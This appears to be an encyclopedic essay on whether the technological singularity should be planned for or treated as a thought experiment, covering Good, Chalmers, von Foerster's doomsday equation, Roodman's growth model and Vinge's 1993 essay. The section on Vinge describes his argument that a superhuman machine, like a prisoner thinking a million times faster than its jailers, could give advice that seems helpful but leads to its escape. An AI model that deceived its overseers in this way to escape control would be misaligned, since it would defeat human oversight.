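# Should the technological singularity be planned for, or used as a thought experiment about how technology disrupts society?

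## What "the singularity" means, and how a thought experiment differs from a forecast and a plan

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier models of society stop working. In most versions of the idea, this happens because artificial intelligence systems take over the research that produces their successors, which soon far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians, science fiction writers and engineers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived.

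Writers disagree about what the idea of a technological singularity is useful for. Some treat it as a forecast credible enough that governments and companies should prepare now. Others think it is useful only as a thought experiment for thinking about social disruption, not as a basis for concrete plans. Social disruption here means change that stops institutions, jobs, norms or concepts from working as they did, rather than just adding a new tool. Writers disagree partly because they often mean different things by "singularity". Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, and most of the argument concerns three of them.

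### Three senses of the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam briefly mentioned a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. This single sentence is in Ulam's words, not von Neumann's, and it gives no mechanism or date and does not mention thinking machines. It is most naturally read as describing a limit on foresight, a point after which experience of how societies work is no longer a guide. Vernor Vinge kept this sense in the 1993 essay excerpted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, where he wrote of a point where "our old models must be discarded".

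The British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), supplied a mechanism. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
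4. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. The mechanism behind it is called recursive self-improvement.

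Once such a machine exists, steps 1 to 3 follow almost by definition, but step 4 does not. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument's premises. He used "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for machines as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued from the premises that there will be AI before long (within centuries), AI+ soon after (within decades), and AI++ soon after that (again within decades). The last premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

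The thesis may be false. Suppose that a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even over endless generations, intelligence would rise only about 21 percent above where it began. But Chalmers noted that the thesis need not hold forever. If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, it only has to hold for a hundred. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or deliberate prevention.

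The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. If good programmers build systems that program better than they do, and those systems do the same in turn, then programming ability will keep rising. Skills that go along with programming will rise too, while others stay the same. Chalmers suggested that scientific ability is more likely to rise this way than happiness.

Accelerating change is the loosest of the three senses. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later predicted that technical progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The best-known modern version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but that a steeper S-curve follows each one,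 so progress as a whole stays exponential. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s.

An exponential curve doubles at fixed intervals, never reaches infinity and looks the same from every point along it, so nothing in the curve marks one year as the singularity. To mark a year, the growth rate has to rise with size. Sandberg gives a simple model, dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic and X becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who believe X would actually become infinite. He thought such a model could still fit well for a while and then fail, and that the date when X becomes infinite could hint at a coming change of regime.

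In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to make predictions about 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which a strict believer in the limit on foresight rejects. That person also assumes that progress keeps its old pace once machines do the research, which a strict believer in the intelligence explosion rejects. So evidence for one sense of "the singularity" may not support another. Altman's description of "one crazy exponential" without a single tipping point, for instance, is a claim about accelerating change.

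### One school, five ways to think about its future

Thought experiments, projections, forecasts, scenarios and plans are easy to mix up. Take a town with one primary school and 800 pupils.

A thought experiment is an imagined situation worked through to learn what follows from its assumptions, with no claim that it will happen. For example, a head teacher might imagine 800 more children arriving on Monday. The classrooms could run in two shifts and the buses could make two trips, but the kitchen cannot cook twice before noon. The teacher doesn't expect the children, but has learned that the kitchen would fail first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual procedure as imagining a situation, letting it run, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. That conclusion can be wrong, as it was when the Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing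 a spear at the edge of the universe. He reasoned that either the spear flies on or something beyond the edge stops it, so there is no edge and space must be infinite. The inference fails because something can be finite without having an edge, as a circle is.

The town's statistician calculates that the school will have 1,100 pupils in 2036 if birth rates stay the same and 40 new families arrive each year. This is a projection, which describes what will happen if stated trends or assumptions hold. The U.S. Census Bureau sometimes publishes several projections for the same population, each with different assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, caution that such figures are not unconditional forecasts, "although many users may want to interpret them that way".

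A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so that others can score it. For example, a forecast might give a 70 percent chance that a school will have more than 1,000 pupils in September 2036. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent story of one possible future, with or without a probability. In a scenario for the same school, a battery factory might open in 2029, young families arrive, the school rents cabins as classrooms for their children, and the factory closes in 2034.

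A plan commits someone to do something. The town might enlarge the kitchen now, which is cheap and would help in most futures (a robust action). It might also promise to build a new wing if enrolment passes 950 (an if-then commitment, which ties a stated measure to a stated warning sign). The idea of enlarging the kitchen came from the thought experiment, so a plan doesn't have to wait for a forecast. Plans can also change the thing they plan for. Planetizen's *Are Census Projections Good Assumptions?* points out that a community that hands out building rights to match projected growth will probably get that growth.

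Good mixed these genres in a single paper. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) calls his argument a "famous thought experiment", which is a fair description of its four steps. But Good opened the paper with something close to a recommendation, that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. That forecast failed, which counts against his timing but does not affect the four steps.

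Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) is closer to a pure thought experiment. Hutter defined a singularity strictly as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and conceded that the laws of physics probably rule it out. He then assumed that no disaster or decision stopped the approach to it, and asked what outsiders would see. He reasoned that if a fixed amount of matter were turned into better and better computers, outsiders would soon lose track of what was happening inside, because information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise. This gives a government little to plan with, but it casts doubt on the assumption that people would recognise an intelligence explosion if they were watching one.

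### The thought-experiment position

This position has no canonical statement. It is a composite of views from several authors, some of whom would reject parts of it, and it comes apart into three claims:

1. *The forecasting claim:* nobody can forecast the singularity well enough to plan for it.
2. *The teaching claim:* the idea still teaches how technologies disrupt societies.
3. *The diversion claim:* planning for the singularity draws attention from better-founded problems.

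Fisher and Severini attribute the forecasting claim to people they call strong sceptics. The philosopher Margaret Boden, for example, doubts the value of long-term thinking about AI in general, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. Past forecasts give them some support. According to Ulam, von Neumann guessed the course of the Second World War remarkably well, but almost as soon as it ended he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely. Confident denials have also been wrong. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now around 92 percent. Anyone who accepts the forecasting claim should therefore be as wary of predictions that the singularity will not happen as of predictions of when it will.

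Sandberg supports the teaching claim by arguing that models of the singularity force their makers to show their assumptions, and that seeing how the outcome changes with those assumptions may matter more than the predictions. In io9's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*, Annalee Newitz supports it with the history of penicillin, which Newitz calls a "Singularity-level" technology. It cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, and its mass use bred resistant bacteria that nobody had planned for. Newitz overstates the reversal, since antibiotics still save many lives, but the pattern of a solved problem followed by an unforeseen one is real. Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010), a novelist's reply, accepts that the criticism applies to people who treat the singularity as a prediction or a social project, and exempts fiction, where writers use it to attack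 that kind of optimism.

Newitz also claims that focusing on the singularity diverts attention, writing that "it's hard to plan for problems when our eyes are on Heaven", but gives no figures to support this. Testing the claim would take evidence about where money, staff and political time go.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Perhaps nobody can forecast the singularity, but the idea is too vague for anyone to learn from it, and the few people who plan for it take nothing from other work. People may learn a great deal from the idea, as they did from the 800 imaginary children, even if forecasts are excellent and planning costs almost nothing. If experts could reliably date the singularity to 2150, and nobody learned anything from thinking about it, money spent on it today might still come out of the budget for problems due in 2030.

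An extreme version of the forecasting claim, that life after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable, makes the singularity harder to use for teaching. If it is true, nobody can work out what would happen in the imagined case after the singularity, so the lessons have to come from the years before it or from milder cases such as penicillin.

### The planning position

The case for planning rests on four premises:

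1. *Probability:* the chance of an intelligence explosion is not negligible.
2. *Stakes:* the consequences would be very large.
3. *Lead time:* some preparations take longer than the warning will allow.
4. *Usefulness:* measures that would help exist now.

Unlike the three claims, these premises must all be true for the argument to hold. Chalmers covers the first two. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He saw an end to disease and poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the possible dangers. He concluded only that people would do well to think about what forms a singularity might take and whether they could influence it. Justifying action now also requires the other two premises.

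Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues for the lead-time premise with the analogy of a terrorist who has wired a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can say when the bomb will go off, but that is no reason to wait. The analogy is a good answer to the objection that planning requires a date, but it assumes that the bomb exists, which is what the probability premise has to establish. The amount of warning would depend on the kind of intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production, and expects the software loop to have the shortest delays because it needs no new factories.

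The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that it did not know when the intelligence explosion would come and that it wanted to make the consequences good. This is a plan without a dated forecast, but the aim alone does not show that any particular measure works.

The two positions can be compared using one formula. A measure is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of the event, L the loss at stake, r the share of that loss that the measure would avert, and c its cost, including whatever else the same people could have done. People who make the forecasting claim say that nobody knows p, and those who make the diversion claim say that planners underestimate c. The teaching claim does not affect the calculation, so a planner can accept it and still support planning. If L is large enough, almost any p will justify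 the measure, and the same reasoning would support preparing for every catastrophe anyone could describe. The probability premise therefore has to mean more than that the event is possible, and r needs separate evidence.

Some writers combine the two. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi finds no strict singularity in history, because societies eventually absorbed the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and even nuclear weapons into new institutions. He would govern most uses of AI with ordinary standards, audits and liability law, but he wants capability thresholds and kill-switches for the extreme ones.

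### Dropping the idea

A third position is to give up the singularity altogether, both as a thought experiment and as a plan. Sandberg already knew of critics who wanted to avoid the term because its many meanings caused confusion, and George Dvorsky and Naam debated the question publicly in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. Newitz came to this position in *The singularity is officially over* (The Hypothesis, 2022), calling the singularity "no longer a helpful model for thinking about the future". Newitz preferred the "Jackpot" of the television series *The Peripheral*, a run of human-made disasters that leaves a small rich class in charge. Newitz was objecting to the teaching claim, suggesting that people who picture one technical turning point will miss a disruption that comes from who owns the technology. People could still describe Good's loop and look for it without using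 the word "singularity".

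## The 1960 equation that put infinite population on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. This singularity was based on population growth, not thinking machines. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and von Foerster was also a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and societies. The date has passed, so readers can now compare the equation's prediction with the actual population.

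### How growth per person leads to infinity

If births minus deaths per person stay constant, a population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add a limit to this model. As numbers rise, animals compete for food and attract predators, so growth per head falls and the population levels off in an S-curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes roughly follow this curve.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be different because they communicate. Fruit flies can only compete with one another, but people can form coalitions and, at the extreme, act together against nature like a single player in a game. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth per head. The authors offered this tentatively, and wrote it as:

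a = a₀N^(1/k)

N is the population, a is growth per person per year, and a₀ and k are constants that they estimated from data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the current date, t₀ is the date the authors called doomsday, and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. As t approaches t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and N rises without limit. This is the hyperbolic growth of Sandberg's model, with φ equal to 1 + 1/k.

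The same formula gives the doubling time. If τ is the number of years left until doomsday, N doubles when the time left falls to τ × 2^(−1/k), which takes (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × τ years. When k is 1, that is half the time left. A population with 64 years to go would double in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than 64 years, so the formula produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

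To test the idea, the authors fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the literature, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960. They used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The fit gave a doomsday of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K at 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k at 0.99. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. With k so close to 1, φ is about 2, so a population twice as large grows about twice as fast per head.

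The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the time left until doomsday, but its general formula, with k at 0.99, gives 0.503. For 1960, the formula gives a doubling time of 34 years instead of 30. This small slip doesn't affect the doomsday date.

The decimal .87 corresponds to about 13 November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Newsweek that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Cohen also pointed to the margin of error, which runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

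The authors had a more serious reason for trusting the rough date. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The error shrinks mostly because the date gets closer. As a share of the time remaining, it is up to a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the authors themselves. Still, the same curve fitted more than a thousand years of data, which most population models could not do.

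### The curve kept up until the 1990s

The fitted equation gives a population for any year before doomsday. The table sets four of these against United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Equation | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades the real population ran slightly ahead of the curve. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who has collected the debate in *Papers on World Population*, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. A year or two later the curve rose above the UN figures, and the gap then grew large. On 13 November 2026 the world had around 8.3 billion people, according to UN data cited in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world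 would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

The equation's mechanism stopped working about 25 years before the population totals showed it. The equation needed the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.7 percent a year in 1968 to 14 percent in 2020. Instead, world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Someone who checked only the totals in 1990 would have found that they still fit the equation very well.

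The obvious alternative was an S-curve, in which growth slows as the population nears a ceiling, but it had done worse. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others assumed that human populations follow such a curve and predicted a series of ceilings. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* reports that the world's population passed each of them without pause. Von Foerster and colleagues dropped the ceiling and got a better fit to the past and about 30 years of good predictions, but also the absurd result that the population would become infinite.

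"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defended its extrapolation on the grounds that doomsday lay only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is correct in years, but the measure that matters for this equation is doublings. On the equation's own figures, the population had doubled only about five times between the birth of Christ and 1960. It would have had to double another six times by the start of 2026, more than in the entire record, to reach about 200 billion.

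Biology would have stopped the curve in any case. From about May 2025, the equation has the population doubling in less than nine months, which would require every woman and girl on Earth to bear twins in that time. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges that the formula has limits. It runs the equation backwards for fun and finds that the population falls to a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. It explains that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning so far back, but doesn't say when the assumption would lose its meaning in the future.

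### What the authors meant by it

Journalists took the date as a prediction. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", though it did list the conditions the date depended on: a cooperative world society, an unlimited supply of food, and no nuclear war or other large disaster.

The paper's subtitle is a projection, since it says population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown". Later the paper drops this condition and makes a forecast with an error margin: "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Its authors were also confident that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They thought the danger to their descendants was running out of room and being "squeezed to death".

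The paper's prediction that food would not run out has held up much better than its prediction about squeezing. In the 1960s many people expected mass famine, and the bestseller *The Population Bomb* predicted it in 1968. Farmers have instead fed a population that has grown from 3 billion to more than 8 billion. There have been terrible famines since 1960, but no general failure of the food supply.

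*Science* received letters of objection, and the authors answered some of them in 1961. In April 1962 they published another reply, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". That distinction fully defends their 1960 subtitle, because population did not keep growing as it had and the projection was therefore never tested. It is a weaker defence of the sentence about predicting doomsday within ten years, and of the claim that three more generations could rely on technology. Demographers in official agencies use the same defence when they call their figures projections, which leaves the responsibility with whoever treats them as forecasts.

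"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also outlines a plan. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It treats the choice of level as secondary and keeping to it as the hard part. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the mechanism had to work on births, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions proposals for legislation and for heavy taxes on larger families without choosing between them, and mocks the idea of sending the surplus population into space.

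A thermostat compares the present temperature with the setting and reacts, without needing a forecast. A peoplo-stat would likewise compare births with deaths. The doomsday prediction was meant to add urgency, and like the head teacher's 800 imaginary children, it could be useful even if nobody expected it to come true.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how seriously to take the date. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the 1960 paper in *Science* under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall credited its modelling and early successes and recorded its final failure. Rocha thinks that this misses the joke. In his account, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a bad guide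 to a system that adapts and regulates itself, and that people should act on population growth before finite resources limited it.

Rocha is sympathetic to von Foerster, who helped him early in his career, and he is reporting conversations from long ago. The paper supports him on the need to act, but gives less support to the idea that von Foerster expected society to regulate itself. Von Foerster and his colleagues called the peoplo-stat "extraordinarily difficult" to establish and wrote that the gap between births and deaths was "widening every minute".

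But the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. That is more or less the cut the 1960 paper called for, though population is still growing, partly because death rates fell too. Cohen's criticism is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Von Foerster did allow for smaller families, but he expected them to need a control mechanism. He didn't foresee that millions of couples would each choose to have fewer children for their own reasons.

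*Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes the fall in births to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. The recent decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. The 1960 equation leaves out the cost of having children because its only variable is population.

The trouble with projections was still evident in 2026, when a new mathematical model revisited von Foerster's scenario and reached readers through headlines such as Gizmodo's *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests*. The physicist Alessio Zaccone, its co-author, explained that the model was "not a forecast" but an illustration of how sensitive populations may be to sudden changes. Readers will probably remember the date in the headline better than his explanation.

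### Did curves like this lead to good policy?

Several governments acted on the fear behind the 1960 equation, though it is hard to find one that acted on the equation itself. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indian officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. China limited most urban couples to one child from around 1980 until 2015. The Chinese policy is directly linked to population curves, because the missile scientist Song Jian used computer projections to help argue for it. One projection assumed that births would stay at three per woman and gave a Chinese population of more than four billion by 2080.

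Like von Foerster's, that projection wrongly held a rate fixed when it was already changing. Births per woman in China had fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, before the one-child rule, and demographers still argue about how much further the rule lowered them. In the formula p × r × L, the disaster may have looked likely (high p) and large (high L), but r, the share of it that coercion would avert, was small if births were going to fall anyway. The rule led to forced abortions and sterilisations, and to a generation with far more boys than girls.

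Specialists had raised a different objection early on. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* describes how many American demographers distrusted the simple link between more people and a ruined environment. Ansley Coale argued in 1968 that even half the American population of the day could poison the air and drinking water if nobody regulated waste. Demographers who shared this view preferred to regulate pollution directly. Coale's argument is an early form of the diversion claim, and it is better argued than Newitz's because he could name regulation as the measure that population control was distracting people from. Some demographers disagreed, including the well-known Kingsley Davis, who joined the board of the campaign group Zero Population Growth.

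Voluntary family planning comes close to a robust action, because contraception is useful to people who want it whether the population is heading for infinity or for a slow decline. A quota on births is useful only if the projection is right, and it can be hard to reverse. China now encourages births, and in the United States President Trump has offered tax incentives to new families, as Popular Science notes. A real peoplo-stat would have to be able to raise population growth as well as lower it, but the policies that governments built in the 1970s could only lower it.

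Von Foerster and colleagues can't fairly be blamed for any of this, and a warning can help prevent what it warns of. But there is little sign that their date improved anyone's plans. The useful part was the mechanism, because it showed people that they should watch the population growth rate, which began to fall within a decade.

### Could AI restart the loop?

The equation failed because the feedback loop between population and output broke. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food and goods, and for most of history more output allowed more children to survive. In the twentieth century, extra output increasingly raised living standards instead of population. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, described the result as a cancelled singularity. Machines had made up for some of the missing people, but they could not do research. AI might be able to, and a company could then spend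 money to add researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated.

Economists' growth models give this idea some support. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tries to explain why world output has grown faster and faster over 10,000 years, even though output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. He argues that labour used to build up along with capital and technology, until richer people started having fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that new ideas probably become harder to find. Steady growth then requires a growing population, and growth speeds up only if more output leads to more people. AI systems that do research could take the place of those people.

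How soon a restarted loop would matter depends on its strength. For a rough calculation, suppose output starts out growing at 2 percent a year, which doubles it in 35 years, and the growth rate changes only after each doubling. If every doubling of output pays for enough extra research to double the growth rate, the doublings take 35 years, 17.5, 8.75 and so on, and output reaches infinity after 70 years. If every doubling raises the growth rate by only a tenth, output still reaches infinity, but after 385 years. Both loops are hyperbolic, but only the stronger one would be an emergency for people now at school.

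Roodman made the most careful attempt to measure the loop from historical data. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether patterns in the past could help predict the future. He replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it better measured the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, though the early figures are educated guesses.

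Roodman added randomness to von Foerster's smooth curve to reflect the unevenness of history. In his model, growth still tends to speed up as output rises, but chance events push it up or down, as the Black Death did. He fitted the model to the data and then ran it 10,000 times from the beginning. Real history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs, a close fit. Starting from 2019, the model gave a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never reaching infinite output, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible. The median date was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

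Those odds allow for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but, as Roodman himself says, they depend on the model having the right form, so they aren't the odds of an economic explosion. The 5.5-year margin in 1960 also left out the possibility that the model had the wrong form, which turned out to be the error that mattered.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and measuring how surprising the next observation was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. So the Industrial Revolution looks like a break from the earlier trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. A commenter on the forum version of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought this needed no deep explanation, because models of early growth naturally stop working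 at some point, as the population model did. The economist Michael Kremer had responded to that failure in 1993 by changing his model to fit.

That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it doesn't rule out a restart. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. His curve is also a special case of standard growth models, so it has more theory behind it than a line fitted to data points. It can show that accelerating growth is a normal result when everything that produces growth can itself grow, but not that AI will supply the missing researchers, because the data, which run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, don't measure AI. Roodman concludes only that systems that grow faster as they get bigger are unstable and can collapse as well as explode, and that a funder should try to lower the odds of the bad paths.

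In the simple version of the model without randomness, Roodman's figures for 2037 and 2046 imply that world output would be growing by 8 to 9 percent a year in 2026. Actual growth in recent years has been closer to 3 percent. One slow decade would not refute a model with random shocks, and AI may yet raise growth. If it does, the change should be visible in the growth rate well before the totals, as it was when population growth began to slow in 1968.

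## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay and the writers who read it as fiction about disruption

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, used the idea of the singularity in a novel before he wrote the essay that made it famous. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a handful of people from the twenty-first century wake from suspended animation after fifty million years and find nobody else on Earth. One character guesses that progress sped up until people could raise human intelligence itself, and that they then went beyond anything the survivors could understand. The character calls this "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down" (quoted in Stephens, *The Technological Singularity*, 2015). Unlike von Foerster's singularity, Vinge's does not need a curve that reaches infinity. In March 1993, Vinge presented much the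 same idea as a forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

### Four routes, a date and some advice

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four ways in which technology might produce minds greater than human ones:

1. Computers could "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, could do the same.
3. The link between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhuman.
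4. Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mostly on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous decades. He expected that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept the same range of dates in notes for a talk seventeen years later.

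The fixed dates make this prediction easier to score than most about AI, although "surprised" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 25 percent chance. The window has four years left. Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. Chip makers did hit a limit on clock speeds around 2005, but they kept raising total performance by other means. If he was right, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He admitted that the apparent faster spread of ideas might just be his own imagination fading with age.

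Vinge argued by analogy that existing models would have to be discarded. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can work through "what if" cases in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that did this much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals.

Vinge did not think that anyone could stop the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons gives mixed evidence for this, because most countries kept to it but the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme. Vinge also did not think that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. An hour for them is about 114 years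 for the prisoner, which is enough time to devise advice that seems helpful but leads to escape. He thought that building rules into the machine would make it less capable, and that competitors would leave the rules out.

Vinge thought people could still influence how the process began, or what he called its "initial conditions". He wanted more work on intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, designing decision software that users could steer as well as consult, and building interfaces that would let people use a network away from a desk. He also proposed brain implants for stroke patients, for whom even a connection of 100 bits per second would be a great help.

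Much of this has happened. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, billions of people carry smartphones, and surgeons have put implants into the brains of paralysed patients. These were robust actions, because they were useful whether or not a singularity was coming. It is less clear whether they made one any safer. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer route, but by the end of his list he was sure only that people should consider it. The measures were cheap, but he had no estimate of r in the formula p × r × L, the share of the harm that they would avert.

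### Whether anyone can plan for the unknowable

Taken literally, the claim that nobody can know what comes after the singularity contradicts any advice about what to do. If people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they have no grounds for preferring that it start with an amplified human rather than a machine. Vinge saw the difficulty, and wrote that it might not be clear how to nudge events in the right direction. He also didn't treat the aftermath as completely unknowable, since he expected its minds to exchange thoughts at very high speed and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

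The economist Robin Hanson tried to get the claim stated more precisely. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) describes how he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list. One participant argued that a posthuman whose actions people could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Another participant, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), thought that people might predict some of what superior minds do, much as ants can predict some of what humans do.

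Vinge's own position was milder than his reputation. In a message that Hanson posted as *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge reduced it to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that he liked speculation about the posthuman world. People can still give advice about a future that is less understandable but not unknowable.

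In 2010 Vinge said that people knew no more than before about life after the singularity, but that the run-up should be an easier question. How much this helps planners depends on how long the run-up lasts. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". He therefore advised trying for a soft one by encouraging public research on intelligence amplification and spreading its benefits widely, so that many people could keep up with events.

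The two statements can therefore both be true if the change is slow and the aftermath is partly predictable. If the change is fast, only preparations people have already made will help. The link between his measure and his goal is weak, because Vinge conceded that amplifying people's intelligence might not slow the transition. He also accepted an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" and that a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive.

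### Scenarios for a world without a singularity

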